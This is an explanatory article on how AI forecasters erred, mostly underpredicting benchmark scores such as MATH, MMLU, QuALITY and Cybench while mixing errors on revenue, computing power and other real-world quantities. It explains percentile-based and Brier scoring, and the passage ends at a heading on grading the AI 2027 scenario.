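# Which AI capabilities forecasters underpredicted and which they overpredicted

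## The claim, and how forecast errors are measured

An AI forecast is a prediction of what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, or what they will change, by some date. Researchers, company executives and amateurs who compete on forecasting websites all make them, and people have done so for about as long as the field has existed. Some early forecasts were far too optimistic. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to a review of old forecasts by the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (2016). A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997.

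The more specific claim that forecasters expect too little of AI on tests and too much of it in practice has become common in recent years. The tests are mostly benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. "Practice" means deployment, where people use a system for real work and its failures have consequences. Forecasters underpredict when the outcome comes earlier or the score is higher than they forecast, and overpredict when the outcome comes later or the value is lower.

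Forecasters underpredicted how well AI systems would do in 2025 on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. In one survey, several hundred people forecast the best score that any system would reach by December. The best score at the time was 35%. The median forecast was 62%, and the result was 82%, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the survey. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made an overprediction when he said he thought fully autonomous AI systems would enter the workforce in 2025. Two weeks into 2026 that had not happened, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026).

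In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Javier Prieto (2023) graded forecasts from a prize tournament on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. He found that forecasters underpredicted progress on benchmarks and overpredicted most of the other quantities, such as computing power and counts of research papers. He wrote that this fitted a picture in which AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its real-world impact lags behind, but he had doubts about that picture for three reasons. Some of the computing questions concerned a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference dates than on growth. Most of the forecasts came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

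The best-known wording comes from the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he said that models grow more impressive at the pace expected by people who think human-level AI is near, "but more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". He was defending people who keep raising the bar for what counts as human-level AI. He said that if someone had shown him a late-2025 model in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It could not, so he concluded that such work involves more than he had thought.

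In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, described in her blog Planned Obsolescence "the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate real-world utility". She mentioned it because her own forecasts for 2025 had overestimated benchmark progress and underestimated real-world utility.

### How an error gets a sign

To say that forecasters lean one way, one needs errors with a direction as well as a size. There are several ways to get one, and an invented case shows how they differ. Suppose that in January a forecaster predicts the top score on some benchmark in December. Instead of naming a single number, she spreads her probability over the possible scores:

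| Score in December | Her probability that the result falls below it |
|---|---|
| 45% | 10% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 75% |
| 75% | 85% |
| 80% | 90% |

December comes and the top score is 75%.

Her median forecast is 60%, meaning she thinks the result is equally likely to be above or below that. The result was 75%, so she underpredicted by 15 points. A group's median forecast is usually the middle of its members' answers, though Metaculus gives recent answers more weight.

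The outcome fell at the 85th percentile of her forecast, meaning she had put 85% of her probability below it. Any outcome above the 50th percentile is an underprediction, and a higher percentile means a bigger surprise.

Suppose the question had instead been whether any system would reach 70%. Her table gives that event a probability of 25%, and it happened. This is only weak evidence of underprediction, because events with a probability of 25% should happen one time in four. It takes many questions to tell whether she tends to underpredict or overpredict. If she gives 25% to each of forty advances, about ten should occur. Twenty would point to underprediction and three to overprediction.

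Percentiles have an advantage over plain gaps because they account for how sure the forecaster was. Someone else with a median of 60% who had put nearly all his probability between 55% and 65% would also have missed by 15 points, but his forecast would have been much worse. Percentiles also show when a forecast is lopsided, as many are. For the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026, Cotra gave a median of $110 billion in Planned Obsolescence, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. She would therefore be equally surprised by a result $50 billion below her median and one $190 billion above it.

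Prieto looked at where each outcome fell in the percentiles of its forecast. He first reversed the scales on which a lower number means faster progress, such as perplexity, which falls as a language model gets better at predicting text. If forecasts are unbiased, outcomes spread evenly over the percentiles, with as many between the 90th and 100th as between the 40th and 50th. Outcomes that bunch near the top indicate underprediction. Pooling questions can hide bias. Prieto found no departure from an even spread over all his questions together, and saw underprediction in some categories and overprediction in others only when he sorted the questions by category.

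Forecasts of dates work the same way with the scale reversed, since an earlier date means faster progress. If a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening by a certain date, that date is about as likely to be too early as too late, as Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* explains. If the event happens after that date, the forecaster overpredicted progress.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Some sites add up the squared differences for both outcomes, so the worst possible score in Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* is 2 rather than 1.

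In the invented case, the 25% forecast that came true contributes 0.5625 (the square of 0.75). Squaring removes the sign, so a Brier score alone doesn't show whether a forecaster expects too much or too little. Levermore (2023) checked for both errors when he graded a 2016 survey in which AI researchers predicted when AI would reach a list of narrow milestones. Their median forecasts scored 0.21. Shifting every forecast later by a factor of 1.5 raised the score to 0.26, and shifting them sooner by the same factor raised it to 0.29. Both shifts made the forecasts worse, so the researchers had no large bias toward expecting milestones too early or too late.

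### Resolution, saturation and censoring

A forecast's error can be computed only after someone decides what happened, which is called resolving the question. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions, and the site describes the written criteria as "akin to a legal contract". A yes-or-no question can resolve as Yes, No, Ambiguous (the facts remain too uncertain) or Annulled (events overturned an assumption behind the question). Ambiguous and Annulled questions are not scored, so the record of forecast errors leaves them out.

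Measured forecast errors can change when outcomes are re-judged or scores are revised. After Levermore changed his ruling on two milestones, one of them on the video game StarCraft, the researchers' Brier score rose from 0.19 to 0.21, according to the Rethink Priorities version of his analysis. Epoch AI revised the final 2025 score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review. The median forecast had been 60%, so the underprediction grew from about 6 points to about 13.

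Loosely worded forecasts are harder to score. In January 2026 Cotra estimated a chance of about 20% that by the end of the year an AI system could write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but several people told her that the agents could not explain their work well enough to write such a paper. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she called the forecast ambiguous but said it had been beaten "in spirit".

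A benchmark is saturated when top systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Because scores cannot pass the maximum, forecasts made late in a benchmark's life have little room for underprediction. A forecast of 90% can be at most 10 points too low but up to 90 points too high. Cotra's forecast for a broad index of AI capability implied about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but in January she guessed 80% because she expected progress to slow near the top. The practical ceiling may also be below 100%. When Epoch AI pooled the results of every model it had run on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. The median forecast for the best single system at the end of 2025 had been 88%.

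Grading forecasts before the late outcomes have had time to occur biases the results, a problem called censoring. Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster gave ten milestones a median date of 2030, and by 2026 four have happened. Someone who grades only those four will find that they all came early and conclude that she underpredicts, even though the other six may not happen until 2035. It is better to compare the number that have happened with the number she expected by now. If she gave each milestone a 40% chance of happening by 2026, she expected four, which matches the outcome. Levermore made this comparison for the 2016 survey and found that the researchers had expected nine milestones by the time he wrote, and ten had happened. Prieto's tournament was open to the same bias, since only 69 of its 111 questions had a clear answer by June 2023.

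### Where the line might fall

If forecasters do err in opposite directions, something must separate the capabilities they underpredict from those they overpredict. There are four main candidates.

One view is that forecasters expect too little of AI in mental tasks such as games, language and mathematics, and too much of it in physical tasks that involve handling objects. This idea goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued that what is hard for people is often easy for machines, and vice versa. Robotics is also Patel's clearest example, though he does not blame the hardware. He points out that people quickly learn to do useful work by operating existing robots remotely, so he thinks robots lack the ability to learn as people do. Without that ability, developers must go into a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

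Another possible dividing line is between test scores and real use, whatever the task. A benchmark has a clear goal and a quick way to check the answer, which jobs often lack. Epoch AI notes that the tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, are "clean", with good feedback and little going on in parallel, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. Cotra noted in August that she had picked her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also made them easier for AI. If this is the right line, we would expect forecasters to underpredict scores on programming tests and overpredict how much AI helps programmers at work.

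The reliability a task demands could matter more than whether it is mental work or whether it is a test. People won't use a system unsupervised until its success rate reaches some reliability threshold. For a mathematical proof the threshold can be very low, because software can check each attempt and ninety-nine failures waste only computing time. It is higher for organising a wedding, which happens once. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems were still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests, and she expected their weaknesses in reliability and judgement to matter most in a project of that size. Forecasters can therefore overpredict progress on mental work, and also on a test if it counts the worst attempt instead of the best.

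The last of the four concerns the forecaster. Executives who sell AI have reasons to promise a lot, and the forecasts for 2025 that the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy found unfulfilled came from Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, all heads of AI companies. Forecasters with no financial stake might not share this bias, or might have the opposite one. Motives other than money can also bias a forecast. A writer in The Argument, a magazine, reviewed predictions for 2025 and found that those based on dislike of AI, or on a general fondness for technology, had done badly.

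Many famous cases fit several of these candidates at once, so they don't help us choose between them. A self-driving taxi, for example, is physical and deployed, and it has little room for error. Companies with taxis to sell also made many of the forecasts about it. Cases are more useful when the candidates predict different results. A language model that drafts contracts does mental work, but on the job, where a mistake can be expensive.

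A fifth possibility is that the direction of the error may depend on how far ahead forecasters look. Roy Amara, president of the Institute for the Future, a think tank, remarked that we tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978, but Matt Ridley's *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* reports that colleagues recalled Amara voicing the idea at some time in the 1960s or 1970s. In 1965 the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider cited a similar "modern maxim" that people expect too much of one year and too little of five or ten. If the maxim holds for AI, forecasters should overpredict a capability one year ahead and underpredict the same capability ten years ahead.

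The economist Shane Greenstein offers a reason for each half of the law in Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026). In the short run, he argues, engineers overlook friction such as purchasing rules, training, old routines and departments with rival goals. In the long run, they overlook how changes accumulate once people have worked through that friction. His example is digital music. The MP3 format worked, but there were no licences or payment systems for it, and for some years the main results were lawsuits and falling revenue. Two decades later, streaming had reorganised the whole industry.

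Patel rejects friction as the explanation for AI's slow spread, calling it "cope". He argues that firms hire strangers all the time, and that a model as able as a person would be easier to take on than a new employee because it could read the company's files in minutes. Greenstein thinks the delay will end as firms adapt, whereas Patel thinks it will end when models can learn on the job as people do, which in December 2025 he thought might take another five to ten years.

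## Crowd and tournament forecasts of language-model benchmarks

The clearest record of forecasts covers three language-model benchmarks: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. All three came out between September 2020 and December 2021, when the best systems did badly on them. Paid forecasters, AI researchers and superforecasters (people who were accurate in earlier tournaments) then predicted scores for particular dates, most of which have passed.

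### The three tests

MATH is a collection of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. In one problem, Tom has three yellow marbles, one red, one green and one blue, and the solver must work out how many different pairs he could pick. The answer is seven, because there are six pairs of mixed colours and one pair of yellows. Solvers must produce the answer themselves rather than choose from a list, and a program checks only the final answer, so good working with a slip at the end scores nothing. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) found in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* that the language models of the day scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. They also gave twenty of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and had to calculate by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and one who had won three gold medals at the International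 Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

Hendrycks and colleagues did not expect larger models to change this. The largest version of GPT-2 they tested had fifteen times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the smallest, and it scored 6.9% against 5.4%. That is about 1.3 points for every tenfold increase in size. At that rate, reaching 40% would take roughly 26 more tenfold increases, for a total of about 10³⁵ parameters. They called this impractical and concluded that progress would need new algorithms.

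MMLU has 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. An easy one asks how many whole numbers there are from 25 to 100. A hard one asks whether a salesman who ignored a sign against trespassing can recover damages after being injured by a bomb that the householder buried in the driveway. Guessing scores 25%. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) reported in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that the largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 43.9% and untrained crowd workers scored 34.5%. They put expert level at about 89.8%, using the scores of the top 5% of human test-takers where they had them and educated guesses where they didn't. They thought MMLU was likely to be "an enduring and informative goalpost".

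QuALITY tests reading comprehension with 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). One question asks whether Russell, a character in a story, most fears being disappointed, losing his mind, being lost and alone (the correct answer), or living forever. To find questions that nobody could answer by skimming, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, gave some annotators only 45 seconds per question. Most of these annotators chose the wrong answer on about half the questions, and those questions became the "hard" subset. The best model scored 55.4% on the whole set, against 93.5% for people with no time limit. The test may demand less than its creators intended, since according to *L-Eval* (2023) most of the questions can be solved by extracting the right paragraphs.

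### The Hypermind forecasts of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had helped create MATH and MMLU, commissioned forecasts of both benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best score any system would have achieved by 30 June in each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark.

The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt found this startlingly optimistic. He wrote that the top of his own range might not have reached 50%, and that he assumed the forecasters were right and he was wrong.

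On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due, Google published results for Minerva, a language model trained on scientific papers and other technical writing. Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH (Steinhardt, *AI Forecasting One Year In*, 2022), almost the score forecast for 2025. By June 2023 the record was 69.6%, above that forecast. The table compares the 2021 forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Forecast for June 2023 | Result |
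|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 21% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% | 63.4% | 86.4% |

The MMLU forecasts went out of date even sooner. DeepMind's Chinchilla model scored 67.6% in March 2022, exceeding the forecast for June 2023 fifteen months early, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022).

These results fit poorly with Amara's maxim that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The forecasters underpredicted performance on MATH by 38 points after one year. Both results for 2022 also lay in the far tails of the forecast distributions, so the forecasters had been too confident.

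Minerva's method helps to explain the surprise. The model wrote out its working before answering, and it took the most common answer from many attempts. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried step-by-step working in 2021, it lowered their models' scores, so anyone who studied the published evidence that summer had little reason to expect much from it.

Hypermind's forecasters also predicted two benchmarks outside language, with smaller errors. They expected 73.0% on Something Something v2, which tests recognition of actions in video, and the result was somewhat higher. They expected 70.4% on an "adversarial" version of CIFAR-10, in which a system labels small photographs subtly altered to fool it, and the result was somewhat lower. A distinction based on reliability explains this overprediction better than a simple one between tests and real use, because the benchmark is itself a test, and its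 score depends on how the system performs under attack. But this is a single question, and the result fell within the range that the forecasters had thought possible.

Steinhardt considered whether his forecasters had done poor work. Hypermind's software limited how widely they could spread their probability on some questions, which would make their ranges too narrow. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that his range would have included the MMLU result without the limit. He was 90% sure that the MATH result, 50.3%, would still have been above his 95th percentile.

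Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. Its members used different software without that limit. They gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026, but the record reached 50.3% in 2022.

Steinhardt thought AI researchers would probably have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters, though his evidence was thin because hardly any researchers had recorded a prediction. He had considered the Hypermind forecasts too bold himself, and he believed that he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that MATH was a pointless dataset because it was so far beyond what models could do.

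### Second attempts in 2022

On 17 July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts of the best benchmark scores in June 2023. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* lists the factors he considered: why Minerva did well, which errors it still made, how much more technical text was available for training, and how fast scores on other benchmarks had risen. He would also judge the outcome if it was ambiguous, which he admitted was "perhaps a bit sketchy".

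This time the outcomes were unsurprising. He had slightly overpredicted the MATH record of 69.6%, which fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and modestly underpredicted the MMLU record of 86.4%, which fell at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd had given similar but slightly higher forecasts on the same day. He judged the crowd's forecasts slightly better than his own, because he had missed by more on MMLU than on MATH.

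The Hypermind forecasters did badly again on MMLU, although they could update until 14 August, a month after Steinhardt published his own forecasts. In July their median for June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining the methods of Minerva and Chinchilla would already give about 74.2%. GPT-4's result was far outside the forecasters' distribution. On MATH they did better than Steinhardt, with a narrower range that still contained the outcome.

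Steinhardt's comparison with experts was less direct, because the experts in his sample had forecast 2024, not 2023, in a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In August 2023 he compared the tournament's forecasts for 2024 with those of Metaculus users, who by then had a year more information. The Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that the MATH record would exceed the AI experts' 95th percentile and a 25% chance that it would exceed the superforecasters'. On MMLU the chances were 30% and 50%. If the 95th percentiles had been well calibrated, all four figures would have been near 5%. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself about equal, followed by the AI experts, then the superforecasters, with the Hypermind forecasters last.

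Steinhardt's reasoning was good, but he expected only some of the improvements he had listed to happen, and most of them did. He also forgot that developers usually train larger models on more data, and that the next record might come from a model with less mathematical training than Minerva, as it did. The first omission tended to make his forecast too low and the second too high, so some of his accuracy on MATH may have been luck.

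The results also depended on which scores counted. In August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code reached 84.3% on MATH, but the question writers had meant to exclude calculators. In one of the competitions that supplied the problems, every answer is a whole number below 1,000, so a short program can often try every possible answer. Some of the outcomes already existed when people forecast them. One entrant in both the Hypermind contest and the tournament later wrote that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score months before the public did.

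### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other fields, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). They worked in teams and earned rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They made their last changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

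By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on the three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
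| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%.

Each figure in the table is presumably the probability that forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the real one. If so, the three results fell at about the 79th, 75th and 57th percentiles of the domain experts' forecasts, and at the 91st, 93rd and 80th of the superforecasters'. The experts' errors were mild. Even an unbiased forecaster would see all three results land above her median one time in eight if the questions were independent, and more often here, because better language models raised all three scores together.

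The superforecasters have less of an excuse. They gave the MMLU result alone a 7.2% chance, so the chance of all three results together can't be larger than that, however closely the questions were linked. They went wrong partly because they hadn't followed the news. In the first round, around July, their 95th percentile for the MATH record in 2024 was 55%, when Minerva had just scored 50.3%. The AI experts seem to have known about Minerva, but only five to nine of them answered the tournament's questions about when advanced AI would arrive, so their figures depend on a handful of people.

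Participants also seem to have underpredicted the cost of training runs. Both groups predicted that the most expensive run in 2030 would cost roughly $100 million to $180 million. Cotra (Planned Obsolescence, 2023) called this a massive underestimate and expected the largest run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025. A reader of the full tournament report commented under her post that the experts had started much higher than the superforecasters and come down after discussion, while the superforecasters rose by less. If Cotra was right, the discussion made the experts' forecasts worse. On existential threats, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months.

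### Climate technology as a comparison

The same forecasters erred in the opposite direction on climate technology, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from domain experts. Plants that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and experts' was 0.60 million, about 30 and 60 times the actual amount.

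If forecasters overpredict carbon capture for the ordinary reasons that plants cost money and take years to build, then overpredicted deployment is not peculiar to AI, and the nature of machine intelligence alone can't explain it. However, the comparison rests on only two quantities, and because both technologies are physical as well as deployed, it can't show which of those traits accounts for the overprediction.

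The domain experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI, where change was fast, and less accurate on climate, where it was slow. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups had nearly identical accuracy. Which group forecasts better may therefore depend on the field, even when experts are forecasting their own speciality.

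### Why simple extrapolation did so well

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule, although they did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

The questions themselves mostly explain this result. Many concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. On such questions, forecasters need a good reason to depart from the trend, and most departures just add noise. Taking the median forecast cancels much of this noise because individual errors offset one another, and it improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

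Neither rule would have worked well on MATH. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues measured a gain of about 1.3 points per tenfold increase in model size, and extrapolating that trend would have greatly underpredicted Minerva's 50.3% in June 2022. A straight line from 6.9% in March 2021, when the benchmark came out, through Minerva's score reaches the low eighties by June 2023, more than ten points above the actual result.

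Extrapolation works better when a quantity has a long history. MATH had almost none in 2021, since people had tested only a few models on it. A commenter on *AI Forecasting One Year In* suggested looking at how scores on other benchmarks changed after publication. On LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Based on that kind of history, the commenter thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance, though he admitted he was speaking in hindsight.

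### Did forecasters learn?

Steinhardt thought the 2021 forecasts were too bold, but a year later he was making good forecasts, partly because he allowed for surprises. For MATH in 2024, his median was 80.7% and the AI experts' was 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. In August 2023, Metaculus users gave only a 7% chance that the record would exceed his 95th percentile. He thought that most novices underestimate how wide a forecast's range needs to be.

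The Hypermind forecasters missed MMLU badly two years running. The superforecasters in the tournament had access to earlier results, and at least one team's written rationale cited the 12.7% forecast and the 50.3% result as a warning against underestimating future progress. The superforecasters still gave the eventual MATH outcome a probability of only 9.3%. By 2025, benchmark forecasts were mostly close, and some were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the result on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, about 7 points below the median forecast in the AI Digest survey.

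The 100% ceiling on scores makes forecast errors shrink as the record rises, even if forecasters aren't learning. The best score also can't fall below the existing record, which limits how far a forecast can be too high. When the MATH record was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be 87 points too low and at most 6 too high. With a record of 90%, a forecast of 96% can be at most 4 points too low and 6 too high.

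Measuring forecast errors in percentage points also obscures how much a forecaster has missed. If she expects a score of 92% and the system scores 96%, she is off by only 4 points, but the system makes half as many mistakes as she expected. If she expects 50% and it scores 75%, the mistakes are again half what she expected, but she is off by 25 points.

A measure with no ceiling is a better test of whether forecasters have learned from earlier surprises. One such measure is the time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. In January 2026 Cotra forecast the 50% time horizon for software tasks at the end of the year. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that by early March the forecast already seemed clearly too low. This is one forecaster and one measure, but she had been forecasting AI for years and had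 the earlier surprises to learn from.

### Where the benchmarks stand now

MATH is close to saturation. OpenAI's o1 model scored about 95% in September 2024, higher than the Olympiad medallist, and by 2025 the best reported score on a 500-problem sample was at least 97.3%. The Hypermind crowd had expected 52% by 2025. Metaculus closed its 2022 question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* to new forecasts in June 2025 and had not officially resolved it by that October.

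On MMLU, GPT-4 was within about 3 points of the estimated expert level in 2023. Scores on QuALITY also have little room to rise. In the same 2025 copy of the site, eleven Metaculus forecasters gave a median of 96.7% for the best score on QuALITY's hard subset by 2030. That is above the 89.1% that people scored on the subset in 2021, though the forecast uses a stricter scoring rule. The highest achievable score may be below 100% because some answers are disputed. The label that Pang and colleagues adopted by majority vote differed from the question writer's in about 4% of cases.

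Researchers have responded with harder tests. *MathNet* (2026) introduced 30,676 Olympiad-level problems from 47 countries in 17 languages. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 69.3%. Scores on MATH began at 6.9%, so forecasters have much less room to underpredict scores on MathNet than they had on MATH.

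## Forecasts that covered both benchmarks and real-world quantities

MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are all benchmarks, so forecasts about them can't show whether the same people expect too much of AI elsewhere. Several groups have forecast both benchmark scores and real-world quantities such as revenue and adoption. If the common view is right, their benchmark forecasts should be too low and their real-world forecasts too high.

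### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

Open Philanthropy commissioned the tournament in 2019, and its questions resolved between six months and more than six years later. Prieto sorted them into four categories: benchmark scores, computing power, counts of new machine-learning papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of certain technology companies.

To test whether the outcomes were spread evenly across the forecasts' percentiles, Prieto ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the widest gap between the share of outcomes below any percentile and the share expected there. With 69 outcomes, chance alone produces a gap of 16 percentage points or more about one time in twenty. Prieto's gap was too small to reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased. The test is coarse, though, and could miss a moderate bias or two opposite biases that cancel out.

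He therefore compared the categories and found that outcomes on benchmarks fell at higher percentiles than outcomes on computing power and paper counts. The 95% confidence intervals for the averages did not overlap. The interval for economic indicators overlapped the one for benchmarks by only 2 percentage points. A regression gave the same ordering, and all three differences were statistically significant at the 1% level. The regression may overstate that significance because it treats every question as independent, but one good new language model can raise several benchmark scores at once.

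Forecasters underpredicted benchmarks and overpredicted computing power and paper counts. They also slightly overpredicted the economic indicators, but by no more than chance could explain. These results match the common view only if the last three categories are proxies for real use, and Prieto doubted that some of the computing and paper questions were very informative about AI at all. The economic indicators come closest to measuring real use, but they showed the weakest overprediction, and they include share prices, which also move for reasons unrelated to AI.

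The overpredictions were large. Outcomes fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, although the second range should hold four times as many. The crowd's accuracy did not depend on how far ahead it was forecasting. An earlier Metaculus series from 2019 and 2020, answered by strong forecasters and AI safety experts, showed no bias. Only 34 of its questions had resolved, which is too few to compare categories.

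### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast the state of AI a year later in a survey by the website AI Digest, which recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Such a group was more likely than most to expect too much of AI in practice.

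| Quantity | When forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
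| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Forecasts were almost exact on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, where 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of a human expert. They were too low on Cybench and OSWorld and too high on SWE-bench Verified, where some forecasters had argued that scores approach saturation quickly once they start rising. The Cybench forecasts were too low partly because many respondents thought developers would withhold high scores on a hacking test to avoid scrutiny.

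Whether forecasters underpredicted or overpredicted FrontierMath scores depended on when they answered. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 24% when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its models. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give a non-expert meaningful help with such weapons. These ratings are neither benchmarks nor real-world quantities, because they concern what a model could do and OpenAI assigns them itself.

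#### The doubt about revenue

The three companies' annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was almost twice the median forecast, the largest error in the survey relative to the forecast. Respondents also gave ranges meant to have an 80% chance of containing the actual figure. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue did, compared with 70% to 87% for the benchmarks.

Part of this error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the combined figure at the end of that year nearer $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of about 3.4 times, which would give about $22 billion from the corrected figure and remove roughly two-fifths of the gap. Many respondents described growth of two to three times a year, which would give at most $19.2 billion from the same starting point. Actual growth was about 4.8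 times, so respondents underpredicted revenue even after the correction.

Some respondents may have forecast total revenue for 2025 instead of annualised revenue, which is higher. Of the 33 who explained their reasoning, nine clearly meant annualised revenue, two clearly meant total revenue, and the rest were vague. This probably matters little, since anyone who multiplied the starting figure by a growth rate was working in annualised terms.

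The survey gives weaker support than Epoch AI concluded to Patel's remark that models were growing impressive quickly and useful slowly. Epoch AI said the survey largely supported the remark, with revenue as a possible counterexample. But revenue was the survey's only measure of how much people used AI, and respondents underpredicted it. Although they overpredicted public concern about AI threefold, a technology can spread quickly even if voters care more about the cost of living.

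#### Ajeya Cotra's scores

Cotra entered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before o3 was announced, and finished third. She reported in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She forecast about $17 billion for revenue, and her forecast for public concern was somewhat too high.

She first blamed the revenue error on misreading the question as asking for the year's total, which turned out to be close to $17 billion. She then realised she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, so the misreading had made no difference. She wrote that if the true starting figure was about $6.4 billion, her forecast was only somewhat too low.

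Her errors run opposite to the common view, and her high rank suggests they weren't careless. But five benchmarks and one revenue figure over a single year are a small sample, and she suspected that she had made the usual errors in earlier years, when she hadn't written her forecasts down.

### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

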